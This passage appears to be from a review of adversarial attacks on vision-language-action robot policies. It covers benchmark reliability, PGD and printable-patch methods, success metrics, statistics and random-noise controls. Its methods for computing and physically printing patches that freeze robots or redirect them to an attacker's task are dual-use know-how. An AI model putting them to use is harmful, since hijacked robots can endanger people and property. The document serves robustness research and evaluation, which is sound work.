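
Small differences in this table mean little. One run of the WidowX tasks has only 96 rollouts, so chance can move a score near 50% by up to about ten points in either direction. *StarVLA* reports the mean of five full evaluations for this reason. Published figures for the same model also differ. Magma, another VLA, scores 35.8% in one of the two papers and 44.8% in the other.

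X-VLA's score depends heavily on how many predicted actions it executes before processing a new image. It scores 93.8% when it executes 30, which takes six seconds on this robot. When Ide and colleagues reduced the number to ten, success fell to 30.2%, and with five it never succeeded. On the Google Robot, a separately trained X-VLA scored between 44.4% and 51.4%, and did best with ten actions. An attack study has to use the same number of actions in its clean and attacked rollouts, or it may attribute a drop to the perturbation when the setting caused it.

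Low clean scores make it hard to measure an attack's effect. OpenVLA fails in about 96% of WidowX rollouts without any attack, so a perturbation has very few successes to prevent.

### Does the ranking hold for newer policies?

Zhou and colleagues, the *AutoEval* team, tested six policies 50 times per task on real WidowX arms and in SimplerEnv. They used the existing sink scene and followed Li and colleagues' instructions to build a drawer scene. Some results agreed, but others were almost reversed:

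| Policy | Task | Real successes out of 50 | Simulated successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-π0 | eggplant to basket | 7 | 45 |
| Open-π0 | eggplant to sink | 47 | 6 |
| MiniVLA | eggplant to basket | 38 | 10 |
| OpenVLA | open drawer | 40 | 32 |
| OpenVLA | close drawer | 46 | 2 |

Open-π0 is an open reproduction of π0, and MiniVLA is a smaller VLA. Moving the eggplant to the basket is one of SimplerEnv's original tasks, so the failure there cannot be due to an error in a newly built scene. The counts for all six policies on that task give an MMRV of about 0.22, compared with 0 in the original test with three policies. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, which can change how the policies rank.

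The most direct test of recent VLAs is even less favourable to SimplerEnv. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7 in three simulators and on a real arm, while varying the scene's appearance, the layout and the instruction. SimplerEnv had an average correlation of 0.40 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.128, compared with 0.79 and 0.030 for REALM, a newer simulator. SimplerEnv's correlation was highest for visual changes (0.70) and lowest for changes to the instruction (0.09).

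This result has limits. The real arm was not one of the two that Li and colleagues had fitted their scenes to. Each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real rollouts, and two of the nine tasks were missing from SimplerEnv. The five policies may also be closer in ability than the original six, which would make them harder to rank. With a different set of five policies, Ide and colleagues found an MMRV of 0.064 against published real results, close to the original figure. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60, meaning that eight of the ten pairs of policies were in the right order.

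The evidence supports using SimplerEnv as a rough filter for policies and scenes like those in the original study, but gives much weaker support for using it to rank the best current VLAs. Many of those cannot run in SimplerEnv because its green-screen method needs a fixed camera, and most leading VLAs also use a wrist camera, as *PolaRiS* (2025) points out. The method may also be hard to transfer to other robots. *WorldEval* (2025) applied the same visual matching techniques to a different robot, and the simulation still predicted real results poorly.

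Some newer evaluations replace the physics simulator with a neural network that generates the video the robot would see. One of these, *RoboWorld* (2026), reports a correlation of 0.989 between its results and a real-world leaderboard for eight policies.

### LIBERO and SimplerEnv compared

LIBERO and SimplerEnv suit different questions about an attack. Policies score high on LIBERO without an attack, so the effect of an attack is easy to isolate, but the result applies to a policy fitted to one narrow simulated world. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the object to be moved stays in the same position across the 50 standard starts, within 0.7 millimetres of its place in the training demonstrations.

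In SimplerEnv, the policy is usually one that could run on a real robot, which makes a successful attack more interesting. But the benchmark's images are partly synthetic and differ from the policy's training data, so some rollouts fail for that reason alone, and a policy that already performs poorly may be easier to disturb. The policy also has no wrist camera, so an attacker who controls the single camera image controls all of the policy's visual input.

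The link between results in SimplerEnv and results on real robots may not hold for attacks. Li and colleagues established it for clean images and for natural changes such as new lighting or a different table, and they compared rankings, not the size of the drop in performance. Even for natural changes, the drop in SimplerEnv can differ greatly from the drop on a real robot. In the 2026 comparison of three simulators, changes in appearance were almost always the least harmful type on the real robot, but in SimplerEnv they did more harm than changes to the instruction.

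An adversarial perturbation may be a harder case, because the optimiser can exploit any image detail that affects the network, and SimplerEnv's images have details that no real camera produces. The background is a still photograph, so its pixels stay the same from frame to frame except where the arm or objects cover it, and the rendered objects do not cast accurate shadows on it. A perturbation tuned to such images could lose much of its effect on images from a real camera. A drop from 70% to 10% in SimplerEnv therefore shows that the policy is vulnerable on those images, but does not by itself predict the drop on a real robot. To predict that, researchers would have to repeat Li and colleagues' paired trials with the attack applied, using the same policies and perturbations in simulation and in reality.

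## How a perturbation is computed and how its success is counted

In most white-box attacks on robot policies, the attacker picks a loss, a number that falls as the policy's output approaches what the attacker wants, and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction lowers the loss. The attacks differ mainly in the output they use for the loss, which may be the vectors from the vision stage, the probabilities of the action tokens, or the steps of flow matching.

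### The perturbed image

Let o be a camera image whose colour values all lie between 0 and 1, and let δ (delta) be the perturbation. Ye and colleagues define the image that reaches the policy as

global perturbation: clip(o + δ)

patch: (1 − M) × o + M × δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The clip operation replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, because an image cannot contain them. The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

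The feasible set contains every perturbation that the attacker may use. For a global perturbation with budget ε (epsilon), each entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε. For a patch, each entry can have any value from 0 to 1, so only the patch's position and area are limited. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) also describes a mixture of the two, in which every pixel of the patch stays within ε of a chosen picture so that the patch resembles it.

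### Gradient steps and projection

The usual way to search the feasible set is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail on image classifiers. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and makes the update

δ ← Π[δ − α × sign(gradient)].

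Here α is the step size, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest point of the feasible set. To increase a quantity, such as the distance from the policy's normal action, the attacker changes the minus to a plus. Using only the sign suits a separate limit on each pixel, because a pixel with a small gradient can change by the full amount allowed without reducing how much the others can change.

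As an example, take a colour value of 120 out of 255, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 1/255. Suppose earlier steps have already raised the value by 7, to 127. The next two steps might go like this:

- The gradient is −0.004. It is negative, so a higher pixel value lowers the loss, and the update adds 1. The perturbation is now 8/255 and the pixel is 128. This is within the budget, so the projection changes nothing.
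- The attacker recomputes the gradient on the new image and gets −0.0002. It is twenty times weaker but has the same sign, so the update again adds 1. That makes the perturbation 9/255, and the projection cuts it back to 8/255. The pixel stays at 128.

If the second gradient had been positive, the pixel would have gone back to 127. If the original value had been 250, clipping would have stopped the pixel at 255, so it would have changed by only 5 units instead of 8.

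A pixel that starts at zero perturbation can reach this limit in eight steps, but attacks take many more steps because the best direction to change each pixel depends on the other pixels. In the FreezeVLA attack, Wang and colleagues took 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 450 steps for a global perturbation.

The fast attack by Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of PGD with a single step of size ε. It assumes that the slope of the loss is constant across the whole budget, whereas PGD recomputes the slope after each small step. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The solutions were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This evidence makes PGD a sensible first choice against a robot policy, but it comes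 from classifiers of small images and does not guarantee that PGD finds the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### Why most attacks use recorded frames

To compute the gradient, the attacker works backwards from the loss through the policy and any image preprocessing that comes after the perturbation. In the π0 tests in *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), for example, LIBERO renders each image at 256 by 256 pixels, and the image is then resized to 224 by 224. An attacker who perturbs the larger image has to include the resizing in the gradient calculation. *DRIFT* avoids this by inserting its patch after the resizing.

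The attacks described here do not compute gradients through the simulator, which calculates how the arm and the objects move after each action and renders the next image. The gradient therefore measures how a pixel affects the current action, but not how that action will change later images.

For this reason, most attackers first record a set of frames and then optimise the perturbation on them. Tae and Lee ran the unattacked policy three times on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks and saved the wrist camera's image at every query. This gave them 696 frames, none from the test episodes.

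However, these recorded frames show only the situations an unattacked robot gets into. Once the perturbation moves the arm somewhere else, the policy receives images that were not in the recording. In one example from Ye and colleagues, three perturbations brought the policy's actions on the recorded frames closer to the attacker's chosen actions than a fourth did, but only the fourth made the robot complete the attacker's task. They had built the fourth by rerunning the policy under attack during optimisation.

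### One perturbation for many images

A perturbation computed for one frame may not work on the next. For a perturbation that works on many frames, the attacker minimises the average loss

(1/N) × [L(δ; o₁, c₁) + … + L(δ; o_N, c_N)],

where o₁ to o_N are recorded frames and c₁ to c_N are the instructions that go with them. At each step, the attacker estimates this average from a small batch. Huang and colleagues used four frames at a time in *TRAP*.

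Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first showed how effective a single perturbation, added to every image, can be against image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They went through 10,000 photographs one by one. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the classifier's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then projected the sum back into the budget, which let each colour value change by at most 10 out of 255. The finished perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.

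A perturbation for a robot can be universal across the frames of one rollout, across different layouts, or across different tasks and instructions, and one that is universal in one sense is not necessarily universal in another. In the FreezeVLA experiments, Wang and colleagues optimised an image for one instruction and tested it with another, and it froze OpenVLA in only 17.0% of cases. Adding up the gradients for 20 instructions raised the rate to 92.0%. On π0, the same change raised it from 2.5% to 25.4%.

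They then made the instructions harder to attack. Before each update of the image, they replaced words with synonyms that made freezing less likely, even when the result was nonsense such as "put the bowl on the see cable car". Optimising the image against these instructions raised the rate on π0 to 54.2%. The rate on OpenVLA rose only slightly, to 93.2%, as averaging over ordinary instructions had already worked nearly as well.

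A universal perturbation has to satisfy many conditions at once. Brown and colleagues point out that their universal patches therefore have to be much larger than a patch made for a single image and position.

### Preparing a patch for printing

A printed patch reaches the policy with different pixel values from those the attacker computed, because the printer and camera shift the colours, the lighting varies, and the camera may view the patch at an angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by averaging the loss over random transformations of the single image or object that it alters, a method it calls expectation over transformation. Each gradient step draws new transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and computes the gradient through them.

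This method produced a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and labelled correctly in only two. However, covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

Brown and colleagues adapted the method to flat stickers. They averaged over many background images and over the sticker's position, size and rotation, so that one sticker would work in different scenes. A classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, but after they added one of these stickers, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

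Wang and colleagues applied random rotations and shears to the patch in their 2024 attacks on OpenVLA. A shear turns a square into a parallelogram, which roughly imitates a view from the side. The supplement gives the limits as 30 and 0.2, probably meaning 30 degrees of rotation and a shear factor of 0.2. In the simulated tests, however, they pasted the patch untransformed at a fixed position for each suite, chosen to avoid hiding important objects. The failure rates in simulation therefore do not show whether the random transformations helped.

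An attacker who knows where the camera is can calculate the viewing angle instead of drawing it at random. Huang and colleagues, in *TRAP*, and Ye and colleagues use a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that maps each point on the flat patch to its position in the camera image. To predict how printing and the camera would change the colours, Ye and colleagues photographed a printed reference chart with the robot's camera and fitted a cubic polynomial to the changes. They used random brightness and noise for the variation that they could not measure in advance. These methods assume that the attacker can take measurements where the robot works, in addition to having the policy's weights.

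### Failure rate and relative attack success

Papers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for several different quantities. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues report the failure rate, which is the share of attacked rollouts in which the robot does not complete the user's task. This includes rollouts that would have failed anyway. Tae and Lee correct for those failures with a relative measure:

relative ASR = (clean success rate − attacked success rate) / clean success rate.

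OpenVLA's average clean success rate on the four LIBERO suites is 76.5%, or 1,530 of 2,000 rollouts. Suppose an attack halves the number of successes to 765, or 38.25%. The failure rate is then 61.75%, but the relative attack success rate (ASR) is (76.5 − 38.25)/76.5, or 50%. Comparing a 62% failure rate from one paper with a 50% relative ASR from another would therefore make two equally effective attacks look different.

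Tae and Lee describe relative ASR as the share of originally solvable tasks that the attack breaks. This description is exact only if the attack never turns a failure into a success, because the formula compares two totals and does not track individual rollouts. Relative ASR can therefore be negative. When they tested a patch made for π0 on π0.5, it was −2.2% on LIBERO-Long, so the robot did slightly better with the patch than without it.

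The denominator can also change within a paper. In their real-robot tests, Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that OpenVLA could complete without the patch. The patch made 43% of these tasks fail, so this figure is closer to a relative ASR than to the failure rates they report for simulation.

### Measuring the actions

Normalized action discrepancy, or NAD, measures how far the attack moves the actions, whether or not the task fails. Wang and colleagues introduced it for OpenVLA. For I components of an action, it is

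NAD = (1/I) × Σ |a_i − r_i| / max(|r_i − a_min|, |r_i − a_max|),

where a_i is the attacked value of component i, r_i is the reference value, and a_min and a_max are the ends of that component's range. If the range is −1 to 1, the reference is 0.2 and the attacked value is −0.4, the deviation is 0.6. The largest possible deviation is 1.2, so NAD for that component is 50%.

Wang and colleagues took the reference action from recorded demonstrations. A rollout has no demonstrated action to compare with, so Tae and Lee used the action that the policy outputs for the same image without the patch. Their comparison measures only the effect of the patch, whereas Wang and colleagues' comparison also includes the policy's ordinary errors.

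A larger NAD does not always mean more failures. Wang and colleagues compared two attacks on the three position components, and the one with a NAD of 14.5% made 89.7% of rollouts fail, while the one with a NAD of 11.4% made 99.5% fail. A small error at the moment of grasping can ruin a task, but the robot may have time to correct a larger one on the way to the object. NAD is still useful for judging physical danger, since a robot that swings its arm widely may do more damage than one that merely misses its object.

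### Chosen tokens and chosen tasks

FreezeVLA defines ASR differently, as the share of perturbed images for which the policy outputs the token that stops the robot. Each image counts separately, so an ASR of 92% does not mean that the robot stayed frozen in 92% of rollouts. If the policy fails to output the token even once, the arm may move, and the next image will be different.

The strictest measure of success applies to attacks that aim to redirect the robot. *TRAP* (Huang et al.) and Ye et al. count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task. An attack that makes the arm miss everything and stop counts as a failure, even though it ruins the user's task.

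An attack's measured success rate can vary greatly with what counts as success. Huang and colleagues placed a printed patch in front of a real robot whose policy first predicts an intermediate result, such as a box around the object it will pick up. The patch changed this intermediate result at least once in 13 of 15 trials (87%), but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5 of them (33%).

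The measures also have different starting points, so it helps to know what each would show if an attack had no effect at all:

| Measure | What it counts | Value for an attack with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | attacked rollouts in which the user's task fails | the clean failure rate, such as 23.5% |
| Relative ASR | lost successes, as a share of clean successes | about 0% |
| NAD | distance from a reference action | near 0% if the reference is the clean policy's action, otherwise its ordinary error |
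| Target-token rate | images for which the policy outputs a chosen token | the rate on clean images |
| Attacker's task | attacked rollouts that complete the attacker's task | usually near 0% |

### How many rollouts are enough

Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 500 rollouts per suite, while Tae and Lee ran 100. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured over n rollouts is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 50%, that is 4.4 percentage points with 500 rollouts and 9.8 with 100. A five-point difference between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is more effective if each was tested on only 100 rollouts.

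The approximation works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is better in those cases:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

On a real robot, Ye and colleagues' printed patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, or 53.3%. The formula gives 0.527 ± 0.225, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 75%. The older method they compared it with succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, with an interval of 11% to 52%. Fisher's exact test gives about a one-in-four chance of a difference at least this large if both patches were equally effective. The result favours the new method but doesn't establish that it is better on a real robot.

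A perfect score is uncertain too. If an attack succeeds in 100 of 100 rollouts, the interval still extends down to about 96%.

These calculations assume that rollouts are independent, which they often are not. Ye and colleagues ran each perturbation five times on every layout, and repeated runs on one layout probably resemble each other more than runs on different layouts. If so, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

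### Controls

Several comparisons are needed before a drop in success can count as evidence for an attack:

- **The clean policy.** It should run in the same test setup, from the same starting states, and execute the same number of actions per query.
- **An unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place.** Any patch hides part of the image, and this control separates that effect from the effect of optimisation. In their π0 tests, Tae and Lee enlarged one competing patch from 32 to 64 pixels a side but kept the random patch at 32, so the larger patch had no matching control. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster as their control, to check that their patch did more than show the classifier a toaster. For an attack that makes a robot pick up a knife, the equivalent would be a printed photograph of a knife.
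- **Several seeds.** The seed sets the random choices made during optimisation, and some procedures depend heavily on it. For one competing attack on π0.5, Tae and Lee report a mean ASR of 34.7% on LIBERO-Spatial, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three seeds. With numbers like these, one patch must have worked most of the time and the other two rarely. More rollouts with a single patch would not have revealed this.
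- **Held-out scenes.** Ye and colleagues built their global perturbations on ten LIBERO-Plus layouts per task pair and tested them on ten others. Average success at redirecting the robot fell from 85.2% to 75.9%. The lower number is the fairer one, partly because they kept whichever version of a perturbation had done best on the layouts used to build it. In *TRAP*, the drop was only from 52.5% to 51.6%, after optimisation on 25 layouts.

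Held-out scenes can still have a lot in common with those used for optimisation. Tae and Lee optimised their patch on LIBERO-Spatial and also tested it on the other three suites, which have different objects and tasks. But the patch always covers the same part of the wrist camera's image, over the gripper, so the test does not measure the effect of moving the patch or the camera.

A comparison between two attacks is fair only if both are optimised for long enough. Tae and Lee gave every method 500 steps, including their own version of an attack from the 2024 study. In that study, Wang and colleagues had run the attack for 2,000 iterations with 50 inner steps each, or 100,000 updates. The policies and optimisers were different, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but the older attack may have scored poorly partly because it was stopped too early. Plotting each attack's success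 against the number of steps would show whether it had stopped improving.

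## How random noise differs from an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation can affect a policy much more than random noise that changes every pixel by the same amount. With random noise, some pixel changes increase a component of the action and others decrease it, so their effects mostly cancel. An attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up.

### The effect on one image

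Take one number in the policy's output, such as the movement along the x axis, and suppose that it responds linearly to small changes in the image. Let g be its gradient, so that gᵢ is the change in the output per unit change in pixel value i. A perturbation δ shifts the output by

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

With a limit of ε per pixel value, the largest shift comes from changing each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. Every term is then positive, and the total is

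worst case: ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of g.

If a coin flip decides each sign instead, the average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

random signs: ε × √(g₁² + … + gₙ²), or ε times the L2 norm of g.

For the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2) and ε = 1, the worst-case shift is 8, while a random shift is typically about 4.2. Only one of the 16 possible sign patterns gives +8.

The gap between the worst-case shift and the random shift widens as the number of values, n, grows. If the entries of g follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, the worst-case shift is about √(2n/π) times the random one. This ratio is about 310 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and about 44 for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072.

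On a linear output, stronger noise could not make up for this difference, because random signs would need an amplitude of almost ten times the full colour range to match an attack at 8/255. Keeping the best of many random patterns would not help much either, since the best of a million typically reaches only about five standard deviations. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a smaller effect than random signs, which raises the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's typical effect from 310 to about 540.

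Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for image classifiers. It assumes that the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's label changes, is not too curved. To change the label, a perturbation in a random direction must then be roughly √n times as long as the shortest one that works, where n is the number of pixel values in the image, counting each color channel separately. For an image of this size, √n is about 388. An attacker who can combine 1,000 randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation only about 12 times as long as the shortest one.

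### When the gap is smaller

The ratio of 310 assumes that the gradient is spread over the whole image. If the output depends on only k pixel values, the ratio cannot exceed √k. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) reports that, on one camera frame from LIBERO, a quarter of the image tiles accounted for 93% of the response of SmolVLA, a small open VLA. If those tiles hold 93% of the squared gradient and it is otherwise evenly spread, the ratio falls only from 310 to about 220.

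Random noise and an adversarial perturbation of the same size can have equal measured effects when the measure saturates. If the noise already makes every rollout fail, the attack cannot raise the failure rate further. Changes in the robot's actions can also saturate, because each action must stay within a permitted range.

Curvature affects the attack and the noise differently. As the image changes, the gradient changes too, so a sign pattern computed on the original image gradually stops being the best one. For random signs, curvature adds an average shift of

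(ε²/2) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ),

where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the output with respect to pixel value i. This term does not cancel from one draw to the next. Doubling the amplitude of the noise quadruples it, so strong noise can push an action consistently in one direction even though the noise itself averages to zero.

### From an error rate to a distance

If noise causes an error even occasionally, there is probably an error very close to the clean image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out this relation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They considered Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value and a flat decision boundary. If the noise crosses the boundary with probability p, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

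d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. The noise vector typically has length σ√n, which is about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. That is about 170 times the distance to the boundary, but the noise causes an error only 1% of the time because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary.

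With a Gaussian-like gradient, a per-pixel budget of 0.19/255 would be enough to cover the distance of 0.23, whereas noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25/255.

The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of several image classifiers were about as close as the formula predicts. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape. If noise causes an error with probability p, it guarantees that at least half of all noisy versions of the image are within distance d of an error. This guarantee does not extend to the clean image.

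For a robot policy, the boundary might separate images for which the gripper closes from those for which it stays open. An attacker who wants one particular output may have to change the image much more than one who wants any error. In the FreezeVLA experiments, the images had to work with unknown instructions. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, Wang and colleagues could hardly ever freeze SpatialVLA, a VLA that also uses 3D position information.

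### How errors add up over time

Errors accumulate faster over the many control steps of a rollout when they point in the same direction. Suppose each step adds a small error to the gripper's position and nothing corrects it. Independent, zero-mean errors with standard deviation s add up to about s√T after T steps, whereas a constant bias b adds up to bT. Over 100 steps, random errors of 0.1 mm typically add up to 1 mm, and a bias of 0.1 mm adds up to 10 mm.

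If an attack also has 310 times the effect of noise on each frame, the total difference could reach a factor of 3,100, but only if the perturbation is the best possible one for every frame. A universal perturbation is the same on all frames, so its advantage depends on how similar the frames' gradients are. It keeps the full advantage if the gradients are nearly identical, but if they are unrelated, its total effect grows only as √T, like that of noise, and the advantage stays at 310. The gradients are probably more similar in LIBERO because its scenes are nearly fixed.

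Feedback limits the position error from both random noise and a constant bias. Suppose each step adds either an independent random error with standard deviation s or a constant bias b, and the robot corrects 20% of its current position error before the next step. The accumulated error then levels off at about 1.7s for random noise and 5b for a bias. Without correction, these would reach 10s and 100b after 100 steps. When s and b are equal, feedback therefore reduces the ratio of bias error to random error from ten to about three.

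This simple model assumes that the robot can see its own error. An adversarial perturbation changes the image the policy uses to correct itself, so it can weaken the corrections or turn them in the wrong direction. Some mistakes, such as pushing an object off the table, also can't be undone, so a brief error can be enough to fail the task.

Action chunks make noise more harmful because the policy computes several actions from one noisy image. If all eight actions in a chunk have the same error, that error acts as a bias until the next image arrives. The total error after T steps is then about s√(8T), where s is the typical error in one action. This is about 2.8 times as large as with a new image at every step.

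### Four kinds of noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for several things that affect a policy differently:

- Fresh pixel noise is a new random draw for each frame. Its errors are roughly independent from one query to the next and largely cancel.
- A fixed random patch has the same pixels in every frame. If the frames look alike, it may push the action in the same direction each time, so its effect can grow like a bias. It also hides whatever is behind it.
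- Natural sensor disturbances include electronic noise, blur and compression. They often change neighbouring pixels together, and blur removes fine detail from every frame, so the calculation for independent random signs does not apply.
- The starting noise of a flow-matching policy is not in the image at all. It is part of every clean rollout, and the policy learned to use it during training.

If the policy's predictions for the clean and attacked images start from different random noise, some of the difference between the two actions comes from the policy's normal variation. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* avoids this by using the same starting noise for both predictions.

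### Random controls in attack studies

Four of the attack studies tested random perturbations alongside optimised ones:

| Study | Random control | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | patch, OpenVLA | failure rate | 28.3% (23.5% without a patch) |
| Tae and Lee | 32-pixel patch, π0 | relative ASR | 3.7% |
| Tae and Lee | 64-pixel patch, π0.5 | relative ASR | 6.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, FreezeVLA | every pixel, 4/255, three policies | stop token | 0%, 0% and 8.3% |
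| Ye and colleagues | every pixel, 8/255, five policies on LIBERO | attacker's task | 0.1% on familiar layouts, 0% on new ones |
| Ye and colleagues | patch, one policy in SimplerEnv | attacker's task | 0% on familiar layouts, 1.6% on new ones |

The patch results are the best evidence that random perturbations usually do little harm to the user's task. In the 2024 study, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 4.8 points, while patches optimised without a target action raised the average failure rate to between 89.7% and 100% in the main tests. The random patch's relative ASR is about 6%, similar to what Tae and Lee found on newer policies.

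The random patch's effect varied widely between suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, it increased failures from 15.3% to 28.8%, which accounts for most of the rise in the average. The changes on the other three suites were between 0.2 and 3.2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The spread in failure rates across the ten Spatial tasks also more than doubled, so the patch probably increased failures sharply in a few tasks and very little in the others.

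This control also differs from the optimised patches in its starting colours. Wang and colleagues started the optimised patches from values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range of valid colours, but drew the control's values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of those draws are below 0 and another 16% are above 1. If the software clips them, about two thirds of the values in the control patch become 0 or 1.

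Tae and Lee's comparison is more informative because they also measured how far each patch moved the actions, which they report as NAD. On π0, the NAD was 3.6% for the random patch and 8.5% for the optimised patch. The random patch moved the actions almost half as far, but it made the policy fail only 3.7% of the solvable tasks, while the optimised patch made it fail nearly all of them. On π0.5, the NAD was 2.7% for the random patch and 20.0% for the optimised patch.

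These differences in NAD, by factors of 2.4 and 7.4, are much smaller than the factors of about 44 and 88 that the linear calculation predicts for patches of these sizes. One reason is probably that patch pixels can take any colour, so the change is far too large for a linear approximation. A random patch also covers part of the gripper, and NAD includes movement in any direction, whether or not it matters for the task. The results suggest that the optimised patch causes failures largely by repeatedly moving the arm in harmful directions.

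An optimised patch does much more damage than a random one only if its pixels are allowed to change enough. When Tae and Lee let the pixels differ from the patch's starting image by at most 0.05, the patch caused no more than 8.2% of the tasks to fail, not much more than the random patch did. With a limit of 0.1, it caused 97% to fail. The patch's effect also depends on the objective it is optimised for. In their tests on π0.5, a patch optimised to disrupt the visual encoder had a relative ASR of only 1.5%, below the 6.5% for random pixels.

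In the FreezeVLA tests, random noise never froze π0 or SpatialVLA. OpenVLA output its stop ("do nothing") token for 8.3% of noisy images, ranging from 1.5% on the Goal suite to 16.2% on Spatial. The rate on clean images would make the comparison clearer, since this token is an ordinary output that can also appear without noise. The random-noise test is still useful for judging weak attacks. On LIBERO-10, images optimised for a single instruction produced the token in 15.6% of cases, only slightly more than the 11.7% for random noise.

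The near-zero results from Ye and colleagues are much less informative about safety. They count only rollouts in which the robot completes the attacker's task, for example by finding a different object and moving it to the right place, and random noise is very unlikely to cause that. On LIBERO, noise on every pixel did so once in 1,250 rollouts on familiar layouts. Noise could have ruined the user's task in every other rollout without changing that number.

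Their comparison of the gripper's paths fills part of this gap. They scored each path from −1 to 1, with negative scores meaning it was closer to a normal rollout of the user's task than to one of the attacker's. With noise on every pixel, the score averaged −0.64 on the familiar LIBERO layouts, which corresponds to a path about 4.6 times as far from the attacker's reference as from the user's. The arm was evidently still heading mostly the right way. However, a gripper can follow nearly the right path and still miss the object by a centimetre, so a complete control would also include how often the robot finished the user's task.

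### Where noise does harm

Random noise at a typical attack budget can still do harm. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* measured how well SmolVLA predicted the demonstrated actions in LIBERO-Spatial. Random-sign noise at 8/255 raised the policy's mean squared error by 66%, which is a rise of about 29% in root mean squared error. If the noise's effect on the predicted actions was unrelated to the policy's normal errors, it shifted those actions by roughly 80% of the size of those errors.

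The study did not run the robot under this noise, and Li and colleagues found with SimplerEnv that errors on stored frames poorly predict closed-loop success.

The same experiment shows that the effect on error depends on the pattern, even at a fixed budget. It was meant to help data owners publish demonstrations that are useless for training but still suitable for evaluating existing policies. At a budget of 8/255, a pattern that encoded the demonstrated actions as colour offsets raised SmolVLA's error by 27%, while another pattern changed it by only 3.8%. None of these patterns was designed to maximise the error.

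Stronger and more structured disturbances do cause many failures. Fei and colleagues included a sensor-noise category in LIBERO-Plus and compared success on its variants with success on the original tasks, in per cent:

| Policy | Original tasks | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 51.4 |
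| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 73.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 |

All of these policies are open VLAs, yet their losses range from 10 to 70 points. A second camera seems to help, since OpenVLA-OFT did 25 points better with a wrist camera than without one. The six newer policies in the IndustrialVLA-Bench runs all exceed 96% success on clean LIBERO, but Wang and colleagues measured rates between 67.2% and 90.2% under this kind of noise.

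These results are consistent with the small effects of random patches. The LIBERO-Plus category includes distortions other than random pixel noise, such as Gaussian blur, which can remove the edges a policy needs to locate an object. The distortions also share no limit such as 8/255, so their failure rates cannot be compared directly with those of an attack that has one.

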